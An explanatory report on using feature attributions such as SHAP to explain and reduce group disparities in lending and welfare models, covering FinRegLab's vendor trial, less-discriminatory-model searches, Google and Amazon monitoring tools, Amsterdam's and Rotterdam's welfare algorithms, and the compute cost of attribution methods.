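Nobody knows the correct list for real applicants, so Blattner and colleagues tested for consequences that a good list should have. In the first test, they sampled extra majority applicants until both groups had the same distribution of a listed feature, such as bankruptcies. They then recalculated the adverse impact ratio without changing the model. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with features chosen at random. The table shows the average rise in the ratio at a cut-off of 10 percent predicted default risk.

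| Model | One listed feature | One random feature | Three listed features | Three random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Small neural network | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| XGBoost | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Large neural network | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

For the two large models, equalising one listed feature raised the ratio about three times as much as equalising a random one. Equalising three listed features raised XGBoost's ratio from 0.63 to about 0.87. The lists were hardly better than chance for the small neural network, where a random choice among 44 features is likely to pick one that matters.

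The method of choosing features made a large difference:

| Type of list | Lists | One feature beats random | Average rise | Three features beat random | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and relation to group | 6 | 98% | 0.17 | 83% | 0.28 |
| LIME or permutation importance | 2 | 88% | 0.17 | 94% | 0.30 |
| No measure of importance | 3 | 19% | 0.06 | 38% | 0.18 |

SHAP had no clear advantage over the other two measures of importance, and the top three features on the worst SHAP list beat the random choice only a quarter of the time. The lists that ignored importance did badly, probably because a feature can be closely related to race while having little effect on the score. Two of these three lists came from unusual versions of a method that lenders commonly use, in which an analyst sets a feature to zero or "missing" and scores everyone again. The trial did not include the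 common version.

A feature can do well in this test even if the model doesn't use it. Someone with several bankruptcies usually has late payments and high balances too, so equalising bankruptcies also brings the groups closer on those features. Like the conditional Shapley value, the test favours features that carry information about the others.

### Changing only the listed features

The second test was closer to the marginal version. The researchers changed all ten listed features at once, in the direction that should help the minority group, and left the other features unchanged. For most features the change was one standard deviation. If the list is good, these changes should bring the standardised mean difference closer to 0 and the adverse impact ratio closer to 1.

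| Model | Mean difference before | After changing listed features | After changing random features | Impact ratio before | After changing listed features | After changing random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Small neural network | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| XGBoost | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
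| Large neural network | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The lists worked well for logistic regression. For the two large models, the mean difference shrank only slightly and the adverse impact ratio got worse on average. Only 4 percent of the lists improved the ratio for XGBoost, and 14 percent did for the large neural network.

Blattner and colleagues point out that in a complex model the same change can lower the predicted risk of some applicants and raise that of others. Their procedure may have added to the problem, because it reversed every listed yes-or-no feature, even when that was expected to raise the risk, but a gentler procedure gave similar results. Changing ten of hundreds of overlapping features also leaves many others that still carry the old information.

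### Agreement between the tools

The researchers counted how many of ten features each pair of lists had in common. They sorted the lists into three classes by their results in the earlier tests. The reported numbers of pairs imply that the best class had three lists, the middle class five and the worst class three. The last row of the table gives the overlap expected between two lists drawn at random.

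| Lists compared | Models with 44 features | Models with 652 features | Models with 652 features, after grouping similar features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best class | 7.7 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Middle class | 5.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Worst class | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| All six SHAP lists | 5.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Random lists | 2.3 | 0.2 | |

The best three of the eleven lists often shared at least five features, but on the large models, two lists that both used SHAP had only about two features in common. That is far more than chance would produce, but a lender that switched vendors would still get a mostly different explanation of the same gap.

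Some of the disagreement is harmless because the tools pick different features that carry similar information. A credit file has separate counts of payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools may pick different counts. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 types, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the overlap rose by one to two features. They conclude that this removes much of the disagreement, but more than half of it remained for most SHAP lists on the large models. Features in matching positions on two SHAP lists for the large models were also more correlated than random pairs, with an average correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.17.

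The lists also depended on the algorithm. XGBoost and the large neural network were trained on the same data and were about equally accurate, but the same tool's lists for the two models had only 3.6 features in common on average. A lender that changes its algorithm would probably get a different list even if its applicants stayed the same.

### A population with more minority applicants

To see whether the lists would still apply to different applicants, the researchers drew a second dataset with extra people from areas with more Black and Hispanic households. The minority group made up 28 percent of it, up from 20 percent. Default rates were also higher, at 34 percent in the minority group and 19 percent in the majority group. They did not retrain the models.

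The study describes the old lists' performance on the new data as comparable, which is true for the standardised mean difference. Equalising one listed feature reduced it by 0.25 for XGBoost and 0.28 for the large neural network, compared with 0.12 and 0.16 for random features. The results for the adverse impact ratio are weaker. For XGBoost, equalising one listed feature raised the ratio by 0.05, down from 0.12 before but still more than the 0.01 from a random feature. For the large neural network, the listed feature raised it by 0.10 and the random one by 0.12.

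Another part of the trial, closer to the problem of drift, required the companies to list the features behind a model's loss of accuracy on new data. The researchers rebuilt each model from the ten listed features and checked whether its accuracy fell as much as the full model's. The listed features did better than randomly chosen ones, but the test was not very demanding, because models rebuilt from ten random features already reproduced 65 to 87 percent of the fall. Lists made by comparing feature importance before and after the change did no better overall than lists made from the original data alone. This part concerned overall accuracy, so it does not show whether the tools can explain a change in a gap between groups.

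### Dropping the listed features

The companies also had to propose less discriminatory alternatives, models that serve the same business purpose with a smaller group gap. US fair-lending law gives lenders a reason to look for them. Five companies made proposals, and the researchers added one of their own:

- Two proposals were to drop the features most responsible for the gap and retrain the model.
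- One was to give some applicants more weight in the training data.
- Three used an automated search for alternative models.

For XGBoost, one of the two feature-dropping proposals reduced the gap but lowered accuracy a lot. The other lowered accuracy without reducing the gap. Reweighting the applicants changed almost nothing, possibly because the proposal used only four different weights. The automated searches each produced several models with smaller gaps. They typically raised the adverse impact ratio by about 0.10 and lowered the AUC by about 0.025.

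The table gives approval rates for the fairest model from each search, at a cut-off of 20 percent predicted default.

| Model | Minority applicants approved | Majority applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models (approximate) | 56% | 78% | 0.72 |
| First search | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Second search | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Third search | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

Some of these gains come from approving more people rather than from fairer models. The third search approved many more people in both groups, which usually raises the ratio by itself. The original models also reached about 0.8 when the researchers moved the cut-off to 30 or 40 percent. The second search is better evidence of a fairer model, since it approved 11 percentage points more of the minority group and no fewer of the majority group. The searches also did better than dropping features on the standardised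 mean difference, which does not depend on a cut-off.

The published error rates for these models are less useful. According to the study, the starting models wrongly rejected 20 percent of minority applicants, and the third search reduced this rate by 23 percentage points, which is impossible.

For logistic regression, dropping features sometimes improved both accuracy and fairness. The researchers attribute this partly to letting the model choose replacements from the full set of 652 features, which gave the new model information that the old one lacked. They did this because so many of the 44 features were on the lists. Among the companies' own models, three proposals to drop features gave inconsistent results. One clearly improved the adverse impact ratio at the 20 percent cut-off but did not improve the standardised mean difference.

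The evidence against dropping features is consistent but limited, since it comes from a handful of proposals. The code names change between tests, so a reader cannot tell whether the features came from the best lists or the worst.

### Why dropping features does so little

When a developer removes a feature and retrains the model, the model relies more on other features that carry the same information. Suppose the risk of default depends only on a person's number of late payments, and each one adds 30 points. Two groups of equal size differ by 0.5 late payments on average, so their average risk differs by 15 points. Within each group, the number of late payments has a standard deviation of 1. The credit file also contains a less accurate count, which equals the true number plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

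| | With the accurate count | After dropping it and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Points per late payment | 30 | 24 |
| Gap | 15 | 12 |
| Standardised mean difference | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Variation in risk that the model explains | 100% | 81% |

When the accurate count is dropped, the gap shrinks by a fifth, but so does the model's ability to tell good risks from bad. Relative to the spread of the scores, the gap falls by only a tenth. The count does produce the gap, but dropping it is a poor remedy.

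*A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) shows the same substitution in models that predict crime. Its procedure repeatedly removes features closely related to race and retrains the model. When features were removed, the importance of related features that remained often rose sharply, which pushed them over the limit for removal too.

The substitution also explains how a list can pass the first test and still be a poor guide to which features to drop. Equalising a feature changes the mix of applicants, and so changes everything related to that feature, whereas dropping it leaves the applicants the same.

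An automated search can adjust the weights of all the features at once. The researchers' version adds the gap to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{group gap}$$

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. Raising λ produces a series of models with smaller gaps and usually somewhat lower accuracy, and a lender can choose among them. A second search adds adversarial debiasing, in which another model is trained to predict each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and training continues until those group predictions are no longer accurate. The third search varies the features and settings without using the group, and a separate team can then measure the gaps.

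These searches are possible because very different models can be about equally accurate. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative therefore exists in nearly every case where an algorithm disadvantages one group.

The alternatives kept most of their advantage on the second dataset. New searches on that dataset did little better, changing the AUC by less than 0.01 and the fairness measures by less than 0.05. When the researchers withheld the applicants' group, the companies could still find fairer models by predicting the group, but the AUC fell by another 0.01 to 0.02 for the same improvement in fairness.

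Lists of features can still help a lender find the important proxy features, some of which it may have to exclude, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). When a field is broken, as in the simulated salary data, a list that points to it is enough, because the remedy is to repair the field.

### Practice and research since the trial

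Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed for their 2026 study said they still reduced gaps mainly by dropping one feature at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

Many lenders would reject even a small loss of accuracy. One interviewee described modellers who turn down an alternative because it scores 0.49, against the original's 0.50, on a standard measure of how well a model separates repayers from defaulters. The same person pointed out that lenders let a model's performance drift down by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it. Lenders that applied the stricter standard would turn down most of the fairer models that the automated searches found.

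Searching for a less discriminatory model also works better on some datasets than on others. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) tested a procedure that compares 100 models on one set of data and keeps the one with the smallest gap. On new census income data, the chosen model had a significantly smaller gap for every type of model and search. On German credit records, the reduction was not significant because the dataset is much smaller and the gap was tiny to begin with. Some of the 99 rejected models can have smaller gaps on new data than the chosen one, so a lender that searches in good faith may still reject the fairest model.

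*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) extends the search across different types of model, using mortgage lending as its example.

*REFRESH* (2024) uses SHAP values to estimate what a model would predict without a whole group of features. A developer can then screen many possible removals without retraining the model each time, and retrain only for the promising ones. The paper's main test starts with 184 features from the records of Home Credit, which lends to people with poor credit histories. Removing a group of related features at once addresses the substitution problem if the group contains all the close substitutes.

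*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) removes one feature at a time from mortgage models, retrains them and tests whether the remaining disparity between groups could be due to chance. It weighs each gain in fairness against the loss of accuracy. Both the gain and the loss are small for some features, such as the co-applicant's sex. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes altering a proxy feature so that it reveals less about the group, as a compromise between keeping and deleting it.

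These studies test researchers' own methods, whereas the evidence on commercial tools comes from the versions companies offered in 2022. FinRegLab (2025) has since moved on to comparing data sources, including records of money going in and out of applicants' bank accounts, and modelling methods.

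## Records from systems in use

There appears to be no published account of an operator breaking down a group disparity by input feature in a deployed system. Ghosh and colleagues built FairCanary for this purpose but tested it only on simulated job seekers. Some lenders may do it privately, since two of the lists that vendors produced for FinRegLab's trial ranked features by how much they contributed to the gap. In published records, technology companies have monitored how much their models rely on each input without comparing groups. A Dutch city did compare groups but did not trace the gaps to inputs.

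### Explanations for engineers

The early users of feature attributions were mostly the people who built the models. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 of them were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations, and the others described how their organisations used them. Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies good practice, so the sample is not representative. Feature importance was the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common way to calculate it. Engineers mainly used feature importance to check, before launch, that a model relied on sensible inputs.

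One organisation helped financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. Risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values before a model went to loan officers. The organisation also planned to average the values over everyone who received the same decision, to show, for example, that age mattered most in refusals. Such an average does not compare groups such as men and women, as an input's share of a gap would. None of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues list in detail involves tracing a group gap to its inputs.

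Several of the data scientists wanted warnings about drift. One organisation could already measure how far each feature had drifted, but also wanted to know which drifting features had a large effect on the model.

### Google's alert

In October 2019 a monitoring service at Google alerted Claudiu Gruia, an engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of users. One feature's attribution had suddenly dropped, and so had the model's accuracy. Gruia retrained the model, two other features took over its role, and accuracy recovered. An investigation found that a move to new infrastructure had left the failing feature, which another team supplied, missing for many examples.

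Taly and Sato (2021) published this account in *Monitoring feature attributions*. Taly is one of the inventors of integrated gradients. The attributions identified the failing input, and people then found out why it had failed. But the fault concerned the model's overall accuracy, and the account contains no comparison between groups.

Google added a monitor of this kind to its cloud service in September 2021. For each feature, the monitor compares the average absolute attribution in live data with the average in the training data, and sends an alert if the difference passes a threshold. Customers can also add up the attributions of related features, such as the city and school district of a house, and track the sum. This helps when retraining moves importance from one feature to a close substitute.

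Averaging a feature's attributions over all users can hide a fault that affects a small group. If a broken field lowers every score in a group that makes up 5 percent of users by 20 points, the gap between that group and the other users changes by 20 points, but the feature's average absolute attribution changes by at most 1 point.

Taly and Sato give an example in which monitoring attributions does not detect a model's complete failure. The correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, but the model repeats the first input. It is always right in the training data, where the second input is always 0, and always wrong in live data, where the second input is always 1. The second input's attribution stays at zero because the model ignores that input. They recommend monitoring the distributions of the inputs as well.

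### Amazon's two separate monitors

*Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that Amazon added to its machine-learning service in December 2020. The tool monitors both feature importance and gaps between groups, but it does not attribute the gaps to individual features.

To monitor a gap, the customer chooses a measure, such as the adverse impact ratio, and a range of acceptable values. The tool regularly calculates the measure and its 95 percent confidence interval on new data. It sends an alert if the whole confidence interval lies outside the acceptable range.

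To monitor importance, the tool ranks the features by their importance in new data and compares the ranking with one made before launch. The comparison uses a score called normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG):

$$\mathrm{nDCG}=\frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here fᵢ and f′ᵢ are the features in position i of the old and new rankings, and a(f) is the importance of feature f before launch. A score of 1 means the order has not changed, and a score below 0.90 triggers an alert.

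The two-input credit example shows how much this alarm can miss. With groups of equal size and everyone at their group's average, income has an importance of 10 points and late payments 7.5. If group B's late payments then rise from 1.5 to 2.5, the gap between the groups grows from 35 to 65 points. The importance of late payments rises to 22.5, so it overtakes income. The score is

$$\frac{7.5+10/1.585}{10+7.5/1.585}=0.94$$

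and the tool sends no alert. With these two features it never could, because the only possible change in the ranking gives a score of 0.94. The monitor for group gaps might still send an alert, but the operator would have to work out which input was responsible.

Hardt and her colleagues' demonstration also omits gap shares, which measure how much each feature contributes to the difference between groups. They trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and found an adverse impact ratio of 0.73 for foreign workers. The features with the largest average absolute SHAP values were having very little savings, the loan amount and the length of the loan. Without gap shares, a reader cannot tell whether any of the three contributes to the ratio. The ratio itself is uncertain, since only about 3 percent of the applicants were not foreign workers.

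In the first few months after launch, 36 percent of the tool's jobs calculated group measures and 64 percent calculated feature importance. Monitoring of deployed models made up 42 percent of all jobs, split evenly between the two kinds. Amazon's automatic model builder started 54 percent of the importance jobs, so the figures probably overstate how many customers asked for explanations.

The British lender Zopa used the tool on a fraud model with several dozen inputs, including demographic ones. Its data scientists tracked each feature's overall importance and told underwriters which features were behind each high fraud score. The published description of this work does not mention comparing groups. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, plans no new capabilities for the monitoring service, according to its documentation, *Feature attribution drift for models in production*.

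### Amsterdam: a gap that changed direction

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city gave journalists its documents, its code and several versions of the model. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, explains how the newsroom analysed them. The accompanying story, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), is a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

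The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input, sometimes adds terms for pairs of inputs, and sums the results. Each applicant's score is therefore already broken down by input, on a log-odds scale. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy features such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

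The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people on welfare, but more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy". The city admitted this label was partly subjective.

To spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, the city chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. The figures for the first model show how much the choice of measure mattered:

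| First model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The gap is 4 points on the city's measure but 18 points on the false-positive rate in the third row. The rates imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed an investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch applicants. The model could therefore wrongly flag only a smaller share of the non-Dutch group, which makes the gap look small when the denominator is the whole group.

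Before launch, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and its investigators checked the results without consequences for the applicants. On the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. Human caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

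The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among cases that had needed an investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and 60 percent of the non-Western cases and 45 percent of the Western ones had needed an investigation. In the standard version of the method, the non-Western cases that needed an investigation get a weight of 52.5/60 = 0.88, and those that did not get 47.5/40 = 1.19. Once the Western cases are weighted in the same way, both groups have a rate of 52.5 percent, and inputs that merely reveal nationality are less useful to the model. The calculation uses only each person's group and outcome, so the city did not need to know which inputs had produced the gap.

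In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. According to the city, it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants had grown, and the city had tried to correct only the gap by nationality.

The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says this pilot ran from June to August, while the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives April to July. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023. The register lists Smart Check as out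 of use, but the entry includes the earlier finding that the model treated most groups more equally than caseworkers did.

The published accounts do not explain why the bias changed direction. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data, but finds the reversal harder to explain. Chance may have contributed. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women, the relative difference would be 22 percent but Z would be only 1.4. At 20 and 24.4 percent, the relative difference would be the same but Z would be 2.1.

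Neither account mentions an attempt to trace the reversal to particular inputs, although this would have been unusually easy with Smart Check. Among people who needed no investigation, the city could have averaged each input's term separately for women and men and taken the difference. These differences would add up to the gap between the two groups' average log-odds. Doing this for both the earlier test and the pilot would have shown which inputs' contributions to the gap had changed.

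The journalists could not do this themselves, because European data-protection law kept the applicants' records inside the city. They designed tests that the city ran, and received only counts of right and wrong flags for eight demographic characteristics, with no information about the inputs.

### Rotterdam: one input at a time

In Rotterdam, outsiders obtained both the model and the individual records. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model combined 500 decision trees and had 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

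In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the technical account of a 2023 investigation by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report that Rotterdam released its model and code but refused to release the training data. The city sent charts of each input instead, but accidentally left the underlying records in the file's source code, which gave the team access to them.

Braun and colleagues tested each input in two ways. They compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women, and then made two copies of the data that differed only in that input. For sex, one copy recorded everyone as male and the other everyone as female. They counted a person as high-risk if the score was in the range of the highest tenth of scores in the training data.

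| Characteristic | Measure | Real groups | Only that input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | Almost 0.02 |
| Parenthood | Parents' share of the high-risk group relative to their share of everyone | Almost 1.7 | 1.09 (one child) |
| Dutch language requirement | Chance of a high-risk score if not passed, relative to passed | Almost 2 | More than 1.5 |

The row for sex is the closest thing in these records to a gap share. Women's scores were 0.01 higher on average. The sex input added almost 0.02 to this gap, and the other 314 inputs together subtracted about 0.01. The sex input's contribution would be exactly its gap share if Rotterdam's model were additive, but it is an approximation because the effect of sex depended slightly on other inputs. The effect was 0.018 for people with children and 0.022 for people without.

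For parenthood, most of the difference came through related inputs, such as relationship history. The results for language show why related inputs have to be changed together. About 20 inputs described language. When the analysts changed all the inputs on Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be rated high-risk as people with good Dutch. No single input had such a large effect.

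The analysis of individual inputs also revealed problems in the data. Age was by far the most important input, and changing it alone could raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with younger people scoring higher. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880, so the model's highest scores by age were based on very few cases. The analysts also found that many people had the language code "0", whose meaning the city did not know, and that these people were more likely than others to be high-risk.

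Changing one input for everyone can produce unrealistic profiles, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The analysts did not know who had broken the rules, so they could compare scores and flagging rates but not error rates.

The analysis came about two years after the city stopped using the model. Rotterdam already knew that age was the most important input, and its code included a check for groups that were over-represented among high-risk people, but the city confirmed that it had not used the check. Accounts differ on why the city withdrew the model. Rotterdam told the journalists that its own assessments had found bias that it could not remove, even after changing its selection of inputs four times. A story from the same investigation, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, attributes the pause to outside auditors, who found that people could not tell whether the algorithm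 had flagged them and that some of the data risked producing biased results. The city later agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

### A model that changed under the same name

Operators increasingly rent language models instead of training their own, so they may not control when a model changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how such changes affect a bias audit. Models from five companies received a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, and decided whether to invest and how much. The tests, run in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, used 248,400 model calls.

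The founders differed only in name, pronouns and university. The names signalled sex and one of six origins. Facchini tested every combination equally often, so no input was correlated with another. The effect of each input is therefore the difference between two average investments, and calculating it doesn't require an attribution method.

Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name a year later. The table gives some of the nine effects Facchini measured, in standard deviations of the amount invested. The October test used the same prompt as the September test, five weeks later.

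| Effect on GPT-4.1's investment | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than ordinary university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female rather than male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

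The nine effects together changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005), while the two 2026 tests did not differ detectably. It is less certain which effects changed. The advantages for elite universities and French names fell significantly if every call counts as a separate observation. But the test used only 36 names, and when Facchini treated each name as the unit and corrected for testing nine effects, no individual change was significant. The advantage for women barely changed.

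The effects measured for each input show that the pattern changed, but the cause is unknown. The prompts in 2025 and 2026 were identical byte for byte, so the change did not come from the test. OpenAI may have changed the way it runs the model, or replaced the model behind the name, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which. The 2025 records also lack the identifier that the service returned with each answer, so the only evidence that they came from GPT-4.1 is the program that sent the requests.

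Only the provider has the old model, so an operator in this position cannot run old applications through it to separate a change in the model from a change in the applicants. Replacing a model can also move a bias to a different part of the decision. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders, and its 2026 successor gave them only about €9,000 more. But the gap between the two groups in the share of founders who received funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An operator who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

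## The cost of computing attributions on production data

Explaining one applicant's score can require the model to score thousands of made-up versions of that applicant. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) identifies these extra evaluations as the main bottleneck in estimating Shapley values, so counting model calls is a good way to compare methods. Small groups also make each feature's estimated share of a group gap noisy, and daily monitoring produces false alarms.

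Suppose a model makes 1 million predictions a day from 50 features, and its operator fills in absent features from 100 baseline rows. On a server that scores 1 million rows a second, scoring the day's applicants takes one second.

### Counting model calls

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the average prediction for every subset of the features. Fifty features have about 10¹⁵ subsets, and each average takes 100 model calls, one per baseline row, so a single explanation would take the server about 3,600 years. With ten features there are only 1,024 subsets, and the same calculation takes a tenth of a second.

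Sampling feature orders avoids most of this work. The software starts from the baseline rows, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time in a random order, and records how the average prediction changes at each step. One order has 51 stages, from no features to all 50, so it takes 51 stages × 100 baseline rows = 5,100 calls. Ten orders take 51,000 calls per prediction, or 5.1 × 10¹⁰ for the day, which takes the server 14 hours. If the operator explains a sample of 20,000 predictions instead, the server makes about 10⁹ calls in 17 minutes.

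The permutation method in the SHAP library also uses ten orders by default, but it runs each one forwards and backwards, which doubles the number of calls to 102,000. Averaging the two directions can remove the effect of the order chosen. Suppose income and credit use add 10 points together but nothing separately. If income comes first, credit use gets all 10 points, and in the reverse order income does. The average is 5 points each, which is the exact Shapley value. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on this kind of paired sampling, proves that a single order run in both directions gives exact values when no interaction involves more than two features. For such a model, the operator needs only 10,200 calls per prediction.

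KernelSHAP takes random subsets of the features, calculates the average prediction for each, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. According to SHAP, the default number of subsets is twice the number of features plus 2,048. Here that means 2,148 subsets and 214,800 model calls per prediction, so the server would need 60 hours to explain each day's predictions.

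Choosing the subsets more carefully reduces the number needed. Musco and Witter prove in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) that a modified KernelSHAP is accurate with a number of subsets proportional to n log n, where n is the number of features. In their experiments, its error was about half that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP.

KernelSHAP's default settings can also distort a gap share. Since version 0.47.0, the software has selected only ten features for each prediction and set the other attributions to zero. If 40 minor features each lowered women's average score by 0.001 but were never selected, the software would attribute their combined 0.04 of the gap to other features. The attributions would still add up to the score, so the total would not reveal the error. An operator who wants gap shares should turn this selection off.

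Integrated gradients takes much less compute, because each gradient call covers all the features at once. With 50 steps and one baseline, explaining a prediction takes 50 gradient calls, whether the model has 50 features or 5,000. A gradient call typically takes a few times as much compute as a model call. Averaging over 100 baselines multiplies the number of gradient calls by 100.

| Method | Calls per prediction | Calls for 1 million predictions | Calls for 20,000 predictions |
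|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random orders | 51,000 | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁹ |
| Ten orders, forwards and backwards | 102,000 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 2.0 × 10⁹ |
| KernelSHAP with default settings | 214,800 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| Equal Surplus value | 5,000 | 5.0 × 10⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| Integrated gradients, 100 baselines | 5,000 gradients | 5.0 × 10⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| Integrated gradients, one baseline | 50 gradients | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |

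### What a cheaper formula gives up

The Equal Surplus value uses only the full prediction, the baseline prediction and the prediction with each feature present alone, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of features. As Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) point out in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, it ignores every combination of two or more features except the full set.

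The Equal Surplus value can give points to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model has three inputs and adds 30 points when an applicant has both a high income and a steady job. It ignores the third input, the type of phone. Each feature alone adds nothing, so the Equal Surplus value splits the 30 points equally and gives the phone 10. The Shapley value gives 15 to income, 15 to the job and 0 to the phone. With 50 inputs, the Equal Surplus value would give each one 0.6 points, so income and the job would not stand out.

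Formulas that need little compute can work well when an analyst only needs to rank features. Liu and colleagues removed the top-ranked features one by one, retrained the model each time, and measured how fast its performance fell. The exact Shapley ranking did best in only one of the four settings where they could compute it. Explaining a gap, however, also requires an accurate estimate of how many points each feature contributes. In the census experiment, the Equal Surplus and Shapley values disagreed even about whether education widened the gap.

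The case for the Equal Surplus value is stronger when every subset of features requires a new classifier, as in the method of Amri-Jouidel and colleagues. Training a classifier for every subset is feasible with four features but impossible with 50, where the Equal Surplus value would need only 51 classifiers.

### Measured run times

KernelSHAP's speed varies greatly between models. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) timed it on six datasets with a graphics processor and 16 processor cores. Explaining 1,000 predictions took 57 seconds on census income data, between 53 and 80 seconds on three other datasets, 436 seconds on a fifth dataset and 43,125 seconds (12 hours) on the sixth. At the census rate, a million predictions would take 16 hours and a sample of 20,000 would take 19 minutes. At the slowest rate, the sample would take ten days.

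The same paper trains a neural network that produces its own attributions along with each prediction, in about 3 milliseconds per 1,000 predictions. However, the operator has to replace the existing model to use it, and the training method does not work for decision trees.

Researchers also limit how many cases they explain because of computing time. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a study of explanations in business research, explained only 100 test cases per model because SHAP was slow. On a server with 80 cores, a SHAP explanation took about 30 seconds on average in one set of experiments and 90 seconds in another, and the SHAP work took 27.6 days in all. LIME took about 0.1 seconds per case, but its attributions need not add up to the score, so an operator cannot use them to divide a gap between groups among the input features.

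### Decision trees

The TreeSHAP algorithms calculate exact Shapley values for tree models without going through every subset of features. One version uses no baseline rows. When a split uses an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training rows that took it. The other version uses baseline rows, and Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, consider it more accurate.

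In the SHAP library, the work for the version with baseline rows is proportional to

$$n \times m \times T \times L \times D$$

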